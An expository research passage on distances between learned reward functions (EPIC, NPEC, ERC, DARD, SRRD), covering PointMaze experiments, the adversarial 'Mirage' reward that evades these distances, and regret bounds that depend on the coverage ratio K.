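Except in the last column, each cell below gives the distances from the true reward under random, expert and mixed coverage, in that order. ERC is the baseline that correlates the returns of whole episodes, and NPEC is the one that searches for the nearest equivalent reward. The last column gives the true return of a policy trained on each reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.19.

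| Learned reward | EPIC | NPEC | ERC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.036 / 0.034 / 0.026 | 0.001 / 0.039 / 0.0004 | 0.010 / 0.091 / 0.002 | −5.47 |
| Preferences | 0.069 / 0.100 / 0.057 | 0.009 / 1.333 / 0.010 | 0.025 / 0.360 / 0.020 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 / 0.520 / 0.404 | 0.817 / 2.706 / 0.488 | 0.549 / 0.523 / 0.240 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 / 0.930 / 0.894 | 1.067 / 2.040 / 1.039 | 0.803 / 0.722 / 0.964 | −30.7 |

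The EPIC distance of each reward varies by less than a factor of two across the three columns, and the ranking of the rewards never changes. The NPEC distance of the preference reward varies by a factor of more than 150. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the effect of this variation by comparing the state-only AIRL reward with the preference reward. Measured by NPEC, the AIRL reward is 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward is under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. The ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5 when measured by ERC, and is between 5 and 9 under all three coverage distributions when measured by EPIC.

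ERC's ranking does not change either, so EPIC's advantage over ERC here is in the size of the distances. NPEC reverses the order of the two AIRL rewards under expert coverage, but their confidence intervals overlap widely, so the reversal may be noise.

PointMaze is also a favourable setting for EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* notes that the true reward in this maze does not depend on the next state. Learned rewards tend not to depend on it either, so impossible next states do little harm to the canonicalisation. The learned rewards also contain little shaping. In the paper's rerun of the experiment with a regression reward, the EPIC distance was 0.015 under random coverage and 0.034 under expert coverage, a factor of 2.3. With time steps five times as long, the factor was 4. Part of this variation may come from the rewards themselves, because each run repeated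 the data collection and reward learning.

### Mirage, a reward built to defeat the test

Gleave and colleagues then designed a reward, Mirage, to make all three distances fail. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one state, the mirage state, where its value is higher than the true reward's value at the goal. The mirage state is far from the agent's start, on the other side of the wall. A random policy rarely gets there, and an expert has no reason to go near it.

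| Coverage | EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward | Distance from the true reward to itself, as estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 | 0.00006 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Mixture | 0.397 | 0.00004 |

The true distance from any reward to itself is 0, so the values in the last column are sampling error. Under expert coverage, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward. Under both random and expert coverage, it is closer to the true reward than any of the four learned rewards is, so anyone picking the reward with the smallest distance would choose Mirage. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL reward.

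Suppose a false bonus of ten times the true reward's standard deviation is added to a small random fraction q of the sampled transitions. Ignoring canonicalisation, the correlation between the true reward and the reward with the bonus is 1/√(1 + 100q(1 − q)). The distance is 0.38 if q is 1 in 100, and 0.016 if q is 1 in 100,000. The harm to a trained agent does not shrink in the same way, because the agent seeks out the bonus even if the policy that generated the samples rarely found it.

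Rare transitions also make the estimate unstable. In the same example, if q is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 32,768 transitions (the number used in PointMaze) would usually contain none with the bonus. The 95% confidence interval for Mirage under random coverage runs from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the four learned rewards are within 1% of the estimate. An unusually wide interval can be a sign that a few rare transitions dominate the result. This sign is absent under expert coverage, where the whole interval lies below 0.0001.

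The mixture works because its expert stretches often take the agent around the wall and its random stretches take it away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues conclude more generally that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including the rollout method, is informative only about the transitions visited during testing. The rollout method did expose Mirage, however, because a policy trained on Mirage goes to the region where the reward is wrong. That policy's transitions would give EPIC excellent coverage, but collecting them requires the training that EPIC was meant to avoid.

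Errors like Mirage can also arise without anyone designing them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied a 20-by-20 grid with an inside half and an outside half, joined by a narrow gap. The agent's task was to stay inside, and the policy that collected the training data mostly did. The data therefore covered little of the outside half, and the neural networks trained on it sometimes assigned spuriously high rewards there. When the researchers trained new agents on a single network's reward, some did better than the policy that had collected the data, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

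### Deliberately poor coverage

Gleave and colleagues also computed the distances under four distributions that they expected to be bad:

- **Shuffled:** states, actions and next states drawn independently from the random policy's recordings, so that the point appears to teleport.
- **Synthetic:** states and next states made of independent random numbers, which also gives impossible transitions.
- **Jail:** random actions inside a square 0.09 units wide, with the goal 0.5 units away.
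- **Wrong corner:** a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

| Reward | Shuffled | Synthetic | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.128 | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Preferences | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | 0.042 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

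The regression reward, which trained a near-expert policy, has a distance of 0.026 under the mixture but 0.705 in the jail, about what we would expect of an unrelated reward. This is probably because the true reward varies little within such a small square, so errors that would be negligible across the whole maze account for much of the variation there.

Gleave and colleagues write that EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changed under only one of these distributions, but their figures show that it changed under two. The jail reorders the rewards thoroughly, and the wrong-corner policy swaps the two AIRL rewards by a margin well outside the confidence intervals. NPEC's ranking changes under the same two distributions, so the two methods tie on this test. ERC needs complete episodes, so it cannot be tested on the shuffled and synthetic distributions. Its ranking changes under the other two.

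### In what sense EPIC is robust

EPIC was robust to coverage for four learned rewards under three reasonable sets of recordings. This may be because the errors of those rewards were spread over much of the maze, so each set of recordings contained a fair sample of those errors. Mirage has its error in one place, and its distance changes by a factor of several thousand between expert and mixed coverage.

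A distance that stays stable across coverage distributions is therefore weak evidence that the distance is correct. Of the seven distributions, only the mixture puts Mirage more than 0.05 from the true reward. A researcher who tried only the other six would have found small distances every time and might have been reassured by the agreement, even though all six gave little or no weight to the same region. Trying several distributions helps only if they differ in which states they reach.

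### Coverage that is too narrow or too broad

A coverage distribution that is uniform over all conceivable transitions puts most of its probability on impossible ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10-by-10 grid where the agent can move only to neighbouring cells. With 100 starting cells, four actions and 100 next cells, there are 40,000 conceivable transitions, of which fewer than 400 can occur, so at least 99% of the probability would fall on impossible moves. The impossible share grows with the number of states, because deterministic dynamics allow only one next state for each state and action.

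Impossible transitions in the coverage distribution can make the distance too small or too large. Suppose that 1% of the covered transitions are possible and that the canonical rewards have the same average and spread on the possible and impossible ones. If two rewards agree perfectly on the impossible transitions but are exact opposites on the possible ones, their correlation is 0.98 and their distance is 0.10. The preference reward has the same distance under expert coverage, yet training on it produced a good policy. If the two rewards agree perfectly on the possible transitions but are uncorrelated on the impossible ones, their distance is 0.70. This second case is a practical concern with learned rewards, because their values on impossible transitions are often unreliable.

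Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage over plausible transitions. This is easy in a small grid, where McKinney and colleagues, for example, used a uniform distribution over feasible transitions, alongside transitions from a near-expert policy made somewhat more random to widen its coverage. In a large environment nobody can list the feasible transitions, so the user has to rely on policies to find them. Even then, restricting D to feasible transitions removes infeasible ones only from the correlation, because canonicalisation still combines states and actions independently.

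In a bouncing-balls task with sparse rewards, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* found that small samples from a random policy often contained no reward. This left the distance undefined, so the paper switched to an expert policy for its test of sample size. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a uniform distribution over states for simple tasks and states from a trained expert for a simulated humanoid. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* sampled 1,024 transitions from competent policies for each distance and used 128 samples for canonicalisation.

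Expert coverage is convenient and reliably includes the goal, but in PointMaze it was one of the distributions that missed Mirage entirely. A small distance under expert coverage is evidence that two rewards agree along a successful route, but an agent trained on the learned reward may take a different route, particularly if the reward is wrong somewhere no expert would go. Mixing in random actions easily widens the coverage. This was enough in PointMaze because an expert that sometimes acted randomly could reach the mirage state. In a larger environment, the same mixture could easily miss a false reward that takes a long and deliberate sequence of actions to reach.

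## When a small distance bounds regret and when it does not

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance bounds regret, but the bound contains a factor, K, that grows when the coverage distribution gives little probability to transitions that the trained policy makes. The bound is therefore compatible with the PointMaze result, in which Mirage was close to the true reward under both random and expert coverage, yet the policy trained on Mirage was one of the worst.

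### EPIC's regret bound

Let R_A be the true reward and R_B the learned one, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for each, and let J_A be the expected return under R_A. The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues is

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

The left side is the regret of following π_B. The right side has four ingredients besides the constant 16:

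- D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) is the EPIC distance, measured under a coverage distribution D.
- ‖R_A‖₂ is the length of the true reward under D, √E[R_A²], which gives the right side the same units as the regret.
- 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all time steps after discounting.
- K is the coverage ratio. It is any number for which D_π(t, s, a, s′) ≤ K · D(s, a, s′) at every time step t, for every transition and for both policies, where D_π(t, s, a, s′) is the probability that policy π makes the transition at step t.

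If D assigns probability 0.01 to a transition that π_B is certain to make at step 7, K must be at least 100. K is never below 1, because the probabilities on each side of its condition sum to 1. If D assigns zero probability to a transition that either policy makes, no finite K exists and the theorem does not apply.

The theorem is symmetric in the two rewards, so the same distance also bounds the loss under R_B from following π_A. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for SRRD, their distance for sparsely sampled transitions. Their bound has the same condition on K, but its constant is 32 instead of 16.

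### How K enters the proof

The distance is an average over D, but the regret depends on the transitions that the two policies make, so the proof has to convert one kind of average into the other.

1. Canonicalise both rewards and scale them to length 1. This leaves their optimal policies unchanged. By the geometric formula for EPIC, the root-mean-square difference between the standardised rewards is 2D_EPIC. The average absolute difference can't exceed the root-mean-square difference, so it is at most 2D_EPIC as well.
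2. Take either policy π and compare its returns under the two standardised rewards. They differ by at most Σₜ γᵗ Σ D_π(t, s, a, s′) · |difference at (s, a, s′)|. Now replace D_π with K · D, which is at least as large on every transition. This is the change of measure. It turns the inner sum into K times the average difference under D, so the returns differ by at most u = 2K · D_EPIC/(1 − γ).
3. Compare the policies. Moving from the true reward to the learned one changes the return of π_A by at most u. The learned reward ranks π_B at least as high as π_A. Moving back changes the return of π_B by at most u. The regret is therefore at most 2u, or 4K · D_EPIC/(1 − γ).
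4. Undo the scaling by multiplying by the length of the canonical reward. That reward is a sum of four terms, none longer than R_A, so its length is at most 4‖R_A‖₂. Multiplying 4 by 4 gives the constant 16.

The first step relies on the geometric formula, which generally fails when the coverage distribution comes from recordings. Skalse and colleagues note that some of EPIC's theoretical results no longer hold in that case.

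A small change to the proof repairs this and also strengthens the bound. Subtract from each canonical reward its average under D, which amounts to adding a constant and is therefore harmless shaping. Then change the measure while the differences are still squared. The mean squared difference under the policy is at most K times the mean squared difference under D, so the root-mean-square difference grows by at most √K. If σ_A is the standard deviation of the canonical true reward under D, the result is

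J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 4 √K σ_A D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ),

for any D that covers both policies.

### How loose the bound can be

The three-by-three grid has 9 states and 4 actions, which makes 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 conceivable transitions. If D is uniform over them, K is at most 324, and it equals 324 if either policy makes some transition with certainty.

Suppose the true reward is always 1 or −1. Then ‖R_A‖₂ is 1, every return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), and regret cannot exceed 2/(1 − γ). The theorem's bound is informative only if it is smaller than that, which requires a distance below 1/(8K), or about 0.0004. The correlation between the canonical rewards would have to exceed 0.9999997. In PointMaze, the best learned reward had a distance of 0.026, well above this threshold. Even estimating such a small distance would be difficult, because the widest confidence interval in PointMass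 was 0.006 with the largest batches.

Much of this looseness is avoidable. With the square-root form and a σ_A of about 1, the threshold rises to 0.028. If D covers only the 36 transitions that the grid's deterministic rules allow, K falls to 36 and the threshold rises to 0.083. Gleave and colleagues give this reason for leaving unlikely and impossible transitions out of D.

The two-room robot example shows how far the bound can be from the actual regret. With all eight transitions equally likely, the distance between R and the learned reward that omits the crossing penalty is 0.30, K is 8 and ‖R‖₂ is 0.5. The theorem then limits the regret to about 190, and the square-root form limits it to about 16. Both limits are larger than the gap between the best and worst policies, which is 13.26. The actual regret is 0, because crossing once and then staying is optimal under both rewards.

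### The same ratio in offline reinforcement learning

Ratios like K have been used for longer in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must find a good policy from a fixed dataset. Researchers there call them concentrability coefficients. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that most earlier results required a bounded ratio for every policy, but that competing with an optimal policy requires covering only the states and actions that policy visits. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that bounding the ratio for every policy requires highly exploratory data.

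According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if the single-policy ratio is finite, a number of samples proportional to it is enough to find a nearly optimal policy. If the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that collected the data.

EPIC's K has to cover two policies, π_A and π_B. Covering π_A is often feasible, since recordings of an expert contain roughly the right transitions. Covering π_B is harder because π_B goes wherever the learned reward is high. Offline algorithms can work with only one covered policy by pessimistically lowering their estimates where data are thin, which keeps the resulting policy near the data. EPIC's theorem concerns a policy that optimises the learned reward without this pessimism or a penalty for leaving a reference policy.

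With other methods, the user can sometimes choose which policy the data must cover. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the error of a recovered reward using several coverage coefficients. One of these involves a policy that the user picks to fix the reward's otherwise arbitrary level, and the user can pick a policy that favours actions well represented in the data. EPIC's users have no such choice, because the learned reward determines π_B.

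They also can't easily check K. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can compute the ratio exactly from data because it depends on an unknown optimal policy. It mentions estimated density ratios and effective sample sizes as approximate diagnostics. The same problem applies to π_A when the true reward is unknown, and finding π_B requires training on the learned reward.

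K is also larger than it needs to be. Suppose D matches the discounted occupancy of the robot that crosses once and then stays, with 10% of its probability on the crossing and 90% on staying in the right room. The robot is certain to cross at the first step, so K is 10. But the proof only uses the sum over time, so it is enough to bound the ratio of discounted occupancy to D, which is 1 here. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* likewise describes bounding the ratio at each time step as a stronger assumption.

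### Continuous environments

In a continuous environment, an optimal policy may follow a single curve through the space of transitions. A spread-out coverage distribution gives that curve probability zero, so the reward along it can take any value without affecting the EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the rewards are Lipschitz, meaning that between any two transitions the reward changes by at most a constant L times the distance between them. Their bound becomes

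J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16 ‖R_A‖₂ · ( α D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ) + L Σₜ γᵗ B_α(t) ).

B_α(t) replaces K and is the larger of two Wasserstein distances, one for each policy. Each is measured from the policy's distribution of transitions at step t to the nearest distribution that is nowhere more than α times as dense as D, where the user chooses α ≥ 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If neither policy's distribution exceeds α times D at any step, both distances are always zero, so the second term vanishes and the formula becomes the finite bound with K = α.

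The theorem defines L for the original rewards, but the proof applies it to the standardised ones, and the formula is correct only with the proof's definition. Otherwise, halving both rewards would halve the regret but divide the second term by four, and the bound would be false for small enough rewards.

The second term doesn't shrink as the rewards get closer, so the formula alone doesn't rule out regret at a distance of zero. A further theorem shows that the regret goes to zero with the EPIC distance if D has at least some fixed density everywhere and no policy concentrates probability on a single point. This holds because a Lipschitz error that is large at one point must also be fairly large in a ball around that point, and D gives every such ball some probability.

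### Any pair of policies, under any dynamics

Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so a bound on optimal policies covers only an ideal case. An appendix to the STARC paper by Skalse and colleagues extends the result. It proves that a constant U exists such that, for all rewards R_1 and R_2, all transition dynamics and all starting distributions, any two policies with J_2(π_2) ≥ J_2(π_1) satisfy

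J_1(π_1) − J_1(π_2) ≤ U · L₂(R_1) · D_EPIC(R_1, R_2).

L₂(R_1) is the Euclidean length of the reward, with no weighting by coverage. The theorem applies whenever the new policy π_2 scores higher than the old one under the learned reward R_2, even if both policies are mediocre. This is because step 3 of the earlier proof requires only that π_2 score higher, not that it be optimal.

The bound does not depend on the dynamics because the proof works with the largest difference between the standardised rewards on any single transition. If that difference is at most h, a policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most h/(1 − γ) in any environment. To relate the EPIC distance to this largest difference, the proof uses the fact that any two norms on a finite list of numbers agree up to constant factors, but it does not specify the constant.

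That constant is the same for all dynamics but depends on the coverage distribution D. A difference of h on a transition with probability p contributes only h√p to a length weighted by D, so recovering h requires dividing by √p. If p_min is the smallest probability that D gives to any transition, U = 16/((1 − γ)√p_min) is large enough. The theorem therefore requires D to give every conceivable transition positive probability. It also measures the loss relative to the size of the reward, not the range of achievable returns, so it does not bound normalised regret.

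### How a small distance permits the worst policy

Consider an environment with a single state, in which the agent chooses one of three actions once, so γ is 0.

| Action | True reward | Learned reward | Coverage probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | (1 − ε)/2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | (1 − ε)/2 |
| Third | −1 | 2 | ε |

The learned reward is exact for two actions and ranks the worst action first. With only one state, canonicalisation merely subtracts the average reward, which correlation ignores. The EPIC distance is therefore the Pearson distance between the two reward columns. Both have a variance of (1 − ε)(1 + 9ε)/4, and their covariance is (1 − ε)(1 − 9ε)/4, so

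ρ = (1 − 9ε)/(1 + 9ε) and D_EPIC = 3√ε/√(1 + 9ε),

which is about 3√ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.001 the distance is 0.094, about the same as for the successful preference reward in PointMaze under expert coverage. Here, however, the agent picks the third action and loses 2, the largest possible loss.

The agent always takes an action that has probability ε under D, so K is 1/ε. The next table compares the two forms of the bound with the actual regret.

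| ε | EPIC distance | K | Bound from the theorem | Square-root form | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (uniform) | 0.866 | 3 | 34 | 4.9 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.688 | 10 | 82 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.287 | 100 | 327 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.094 | 1,000 | 1,069 | 6.0 | 2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.009 | 100,000 | 10,733 | 6.0 | 2 |

The rewards and the regret are the same in every row. As coverage of the third action falls, the distance shrinks in proportion to √ε while K grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the theorem's bound increases even as the rewards appear closer. The square-root form equals 6√(1 − ε) and stays within a factor of three of the actual regret. For the extension by Skalse and colleagues to allow a regret of 2, its constant U must also grow, from at least 15 at ε = 0.001 to at least 149 at ε = 0.00001.

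The argument that the example illustrates has four premises:

1. The distance averages disagreement over D. The learned reward is wrong by 3 on the third action, and the squared error of 9 enters the average as 9ε, or 0.009.
2. D describes how somebody collected the data, and it places no limit on what a trained agent does. An action with a coverage probability of 0.001 can have a probability of 1 under the trained policy.
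3. Training favours whatever has a high learned reward, so an overestimate on a neglected transition attracts the agent.
4. The agent's return depends on the transitions it makes. It loses the full 2, and not 2ε.

The first, second and fourth premises follow from the definitions, but the third depends on the direction of the error. If the learned reward for the third action were 3 too low (−4) instead of 3 too high, the EPIC distance at ε = 0.001 would be 0.091, almost the same as before. The agent would then choose the first action and have no regret. So the argument shows that the worst policy is possible when the distance is small, but not that it is likely.

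An overestimate large enough to mislead the agent becomes likely when many transitions are poorly covered. Suppose 100 poorly covered actions each have an independent 5% chance of being overestimated enough to beat the best well-covered action. The chance that at least one of them is overestimated this much is 99.4%, and one is enough to make the agent choose a poorly covered action over the best well-covered one.

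There is evidence that a learned reward can be adequate on one policy's transitions and fail on another's. AIRL trains a policy alongside its reward. In PointMaze, these policies scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as an expert, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the original policies' transitions but not on those of new policies. McKinney and colleagues warn that researchers who evaluate only the policies trained alongside a reward may miss this failure.

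### Transitions with no coverage

When ε is 0, K is infinite and the distance between the two rewards in the example is 0, even if the learned reward for the third action is changed to 1,000 or −1,000. Since the distance is the same for a harmless learned reward and a disastrous one, the only regret bound based on the distance that holds for both is the largest loss the environment allows.

Lower bounds in offline reinforcement learning use the same construction. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) builds pairs of environments that differ only in the final rewards of two actions that never appear in the data. The two environments in each pair generate identical datasets, so no algorithm can use the data to distinguish them.

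A gap in coverage matters only if π_A or π_B makes an uncovered transition. If neither does, K can still be finite and EPIC's bound still holds. But to confirm that π_B makes no such transition, we again have to train a policy on the learned reward.

### Full support and smooth rewards

Giving every transition a positive probability under the coverage distribution (full support) makes K finite and the bound valid, but it does not by itself keep regret low. The example has full support in every row of the table, and the regret is 2 throughout. Whether the bound rules out high regret depends on how small the distance is compared with the coverage of the rarest relevant transition. At ε = 0.001, the square-root form rules out the worst action only if the distance is below about 0.03.

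In larger environments, full support can make little practical difference. Suppose a falsely rewarded state lies at the end of one particular sequence of 20 moves, with four actions available at each move. A policy that acts at random has about a one in a trillion chance of completing the sequence on a given attempt. The resulting distribution has full support, but any sample of practical size will almost certainly miss the false reward.

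Assuming smooth rewards is a better reply, because it makes the data informative about nearby transitions. If the three actions lie one unit apart on a line and each reward function changes by at most 1 per unit, the error can change by at most 2 per unit. An error of 3 on the third action would then imply an error of at least 1 on the second, which has half of the coverage. The assumption rules out the example, since the learned reward jumps by 2 between the second and third actions.

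The protection weakens quickly as the number of dimensions increases. A smooth error might occupy a region one tenth as wide as the space in every direction. Uniform coverage gives that region 10% of its probability in one dimension, but only one part in ten billion in ten dimensions. The theorem on vanishing regret still holds, but the distance must be extremely small to rule out an error of that size.

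The assumption also fails for many useful rewards. The sparse reward in PointMass jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.05 from the origin, so no finite L exists. A neural network may have a finite L, but the user has to establish it over the whole space, including regions without data.

### Restricting the class of rewards

Prior knowledge about the form of the reward can constrain it further, even where coverage is zero. Suppose the same three actions are at positions 1, 0 and −1, and both rewards are straight-line functions of position. The third action's reward must then be twice the second's minus the first's. That gives −1, so the learned reward of 2 is impossible.

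This also replaces K with a smaller number. If the learned reward is wrong by v on the first action and u on the second, it is wrong by 2u − v on the third. The square of 2u − v is at most 5(u² + v²), which is ten times the mean squared error on the two covered actions. The factor is therefore 10, even when ε is 0 and K is infinite.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) uses a condition of this kind. It measures coverage by directions in a feature space instead of by individual transitions, so data on some transitions can determine the rewards of others. A version of the zero-support problem remains. If the data leave out any feature direction that the optimal policy uses, no strategy for collecting reward labels can recover that direction from the labels alone. In the example, recordings of only the first action would determine one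 point on the line but not its slope.

The restriction helps only if it is narrow enough to determine the uncovered rewards and the true reward satisfies it. If rewards may be quadratic in position, they have three coefficients, so two covered actions no longer determine the reward of the third. If the class is too narrow to contain the true reward, the restriction itself can cause the error. Suppose the true rewards of the three actions are 1, 0 and 2. A straight line fitted to the first two predicts −1 for the third, so the agent takes the first action and earns 1 instead of 2, a normalised regret of 0.5. The distance is still 0 because the third action has no coverage.

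*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on every learner's worst-case expected regret over a class of rewards with limited coverage. The bound holds even if the learner knows which policy supplied the data and which rewards are possible. A learner whose default choice happens to be right can still have zero regret on a particular reward in the class.

### Adding exploratory data

Mixing other data into the coverage distribution directly weakens the second premise, and a small amount can have a large effect. If ε = 0.001 and 10% of the coverage is replaced with a uniform choice among the three actions, the probability of the third action rises to 0.034, K falls from 1,000 to 29, and the distance rises from 0.094 to 0.49. If half the coverage is replaced, the distance is 0.78.

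Mixing sources does not loosen the bound much. If one source makes up a share λ of the mixture and has a ratio K on its own, the mixture's ratio is at most K/λ. An equal mixture of two sources therefore has a ratio at most twice that of the better one. The labelling method in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* relies on a similar property. It concentrates on states that currently look valuable but keeps a share of the original data, so it still covers every feature direction that the original data did.

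But a mixture reaches only places at least one of its sources reaches. Uniform choice works with three actions because it quickly tries all of them, but random moves would almost never complete the sequence of 20. Adding transitions from a policy trained on the learned reward covers π_B. However, if the designers then correct the reward and retrain, the new optimal policy may go to a different neglected region, and its transitions need coverage too.

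*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) treats the choice of data as an optimisation problem. It corrects an imperfect reward using queries to the true one, and bounds the regret in terms of the remaining error on the queries and a coverage factor. The queries must cover a whole path of distributions between the policy that the corrected reward produces and the one that the true reward would produce. This path is unknown because the true reward is unknown, so the method assumes a class of possible rewards and uses the worst coverage factor within it. Its guarantee therefore depends on whether that class contains the true reward.

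## DARD and SRRD, distances for transitions that can occur or were sampled

EPIC's canonicalisation uses impossible transitions even when the coverage distribution contains none. A formula such as "minus the distance to the goal" gives sensible values for these transitions, but a neural network trained on recordings often doesn't, because the recordings contain nothing like them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network's reward for this transition is likely to be arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in the averages it uses to adjust other rewards.

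Two later distances try to avoid this. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to keep canonicalisation close to transitions that can occur. The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) is meant for datasets that contain rewards for only some transitions and where the rest cannot be obtained.

### How DARD transforms a reward

DARD needs a transition model T, which predicts the next state for any state and action. Let A be a random action from D_A. Let S′ be a state that T predicts after a random action in s, and S″ one that it predicts after a random action in s′. Write m_T(s) for the average reward for leaving s, E[R(s, A, S′)], and m_T(s′) for the same average from s′, E[R(s′, A, S″)]. Let M_T(s, s′) be the average of R(S′, A, S″). The transformed reward is

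C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm_T(s′) − m_T(s) − γM_T(s, s′).

The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between two transformed rewards under a coverage distribution D. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of the transition, and the other terms remove it:

- The term γm_T(s′) changes by γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′).
- The term −m_T(s) changes by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)], which cancels the −Φ(s).
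- The term −γM_T(s, s′) changes by γE[Φ(S′)] − γ²E[Φ(S″)], which cancels what the other two leave over.

If the model is accurate, the averages for leaving s and s′ use only transitions that can occur. The average of R(S′, A, S″) can include transitions that can't, because S″ is a state that can follow s′ but may not be able to follow S′.

For example, suppose a robot moves one cell left or right along a corridor. For the transition from cell 50 to cell 51, S′ is 49 or 51, and S″ is 50 or 52. In the paper's sampling formula, the term for the transition from S′ to S″ uses the action that leads from s′ to S″. Two of the four combinations are ordinary moves, from 51 to 50 and from 51 to 52. The other two, a jump from 49 to 52 and a move from 49 to 50 while going left, are impossible. DARD still stays much closer to real transitions than EPIC, which would use jumps of up to 99 cells in a corridor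 of 100.

DARD assumes that the dynamics at deployment will be similar to those in the model. If a door is locked in the model but open at deployment, two reward functions with a DARD distance of 0 may assign completely different rewards to going through it. The paper describes the assumption as reasonable in many physical settings. It also recommends a D_A that covers the possible actions densely, because a policy may try many of them during training.

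### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

The paper compares DARD with EPIC in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a random goal without hitting moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. To get the next states, DARD used a constant-velocity approximation in Bouncing Balls and the simulator in Reacher.

Each task had a true reward and five others:

- **Shaped:** the true reward plus potential shaping based on the distance to the goal.
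- **Feasibility:** the shaped reward on feasible transitions and random noise on all others.
- **Regression:** a network trained to predict the shaped reward on recorded transitions.
- **Shuffled regression:** the same, but with actions and next states shuffled during training, so that the network also learned values for the impossible transitions that EPIC uses.
- **Preferences:** a network trained on comparisons between short trajectories.

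Each distance cell below lists two distances from the true reward, the first under random coverage and the second under expert coverage. The returns come from policies trained on each reward. All values are averages over five runs.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 12.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 78.4 |
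| Feasibility | 0.642 / 0.601 | 0 / 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 / 0.221 | 0 / 0 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 0.014 / 0.006 | 0.012 / 0.010 | 11.9 | 0.027 / 0.061 | 0.031 / 0.130 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 / 0.613 | 0.028 / 0.013 | 12.0 | 0.182 / 0.175 | 0.050 / 0.184 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.697 / 0.650 | 0.110 / 0.060 | 10.8 | 0.165 / 0.170 | 0.064 / 0.251 | 32.8 |

The feasibility reward is equivalent to the true reward on every transition that can happen, and policies trained on it did well. Its DARD distance from the true reward is 0, but its EPIC distance is as high as 0.642, not far from the value for unrelated rewards. The high EPIC distance follows from EPIC's definition, since the two rewards would differ if the dynamics changed, but it doesn't help someone who expects the dynamics to stay the same.

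The same problem affects learned rewards. Policies trained on the two regression rewards did equally well in Bouncing Balls, but the rewards' EPIC distances under random coverage are 0.690 and 0.014. The two rewards differ mainly in whether their training included impossible transitions.

In Reacher, EPIC places the preference reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although the policy trained on the preference reward scored 33 and the one trained on the regression reward scored 82. The paper's standard errors suggest that EPIC failed to distinguish the two rewards rather than reliably misranking them. The gap between their EPIC distances is about one and a half standard errors under random coverage and less than one under expert coverage.

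DARD ranks them correctly, with gaps of more than three standard errors, but the margin under random coverage is only 0.014, which is too small to suggest a safe threshold. A distance of 0.064 goes with a bad policy under random coverage, while 0.184 goes with a good one under expert coverage. The plain Pearson distance, which uses no canonicalisation, also ranks them correctly, giving 0.112 for the regression reward and 0.136 for the preference reward under expert coverage.

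Another test in Reacher used 128 rewards with random weights on the distance to the target, the size of the action and a bonus for reaching the target. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. Much of this relationship depended on whether the bonus had a positive or negative weight. With a negative weight, the agent learns to avoid the target, and a distance between rewards should detect that difference easily.

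### Learned dynamics and small differences between neighbours

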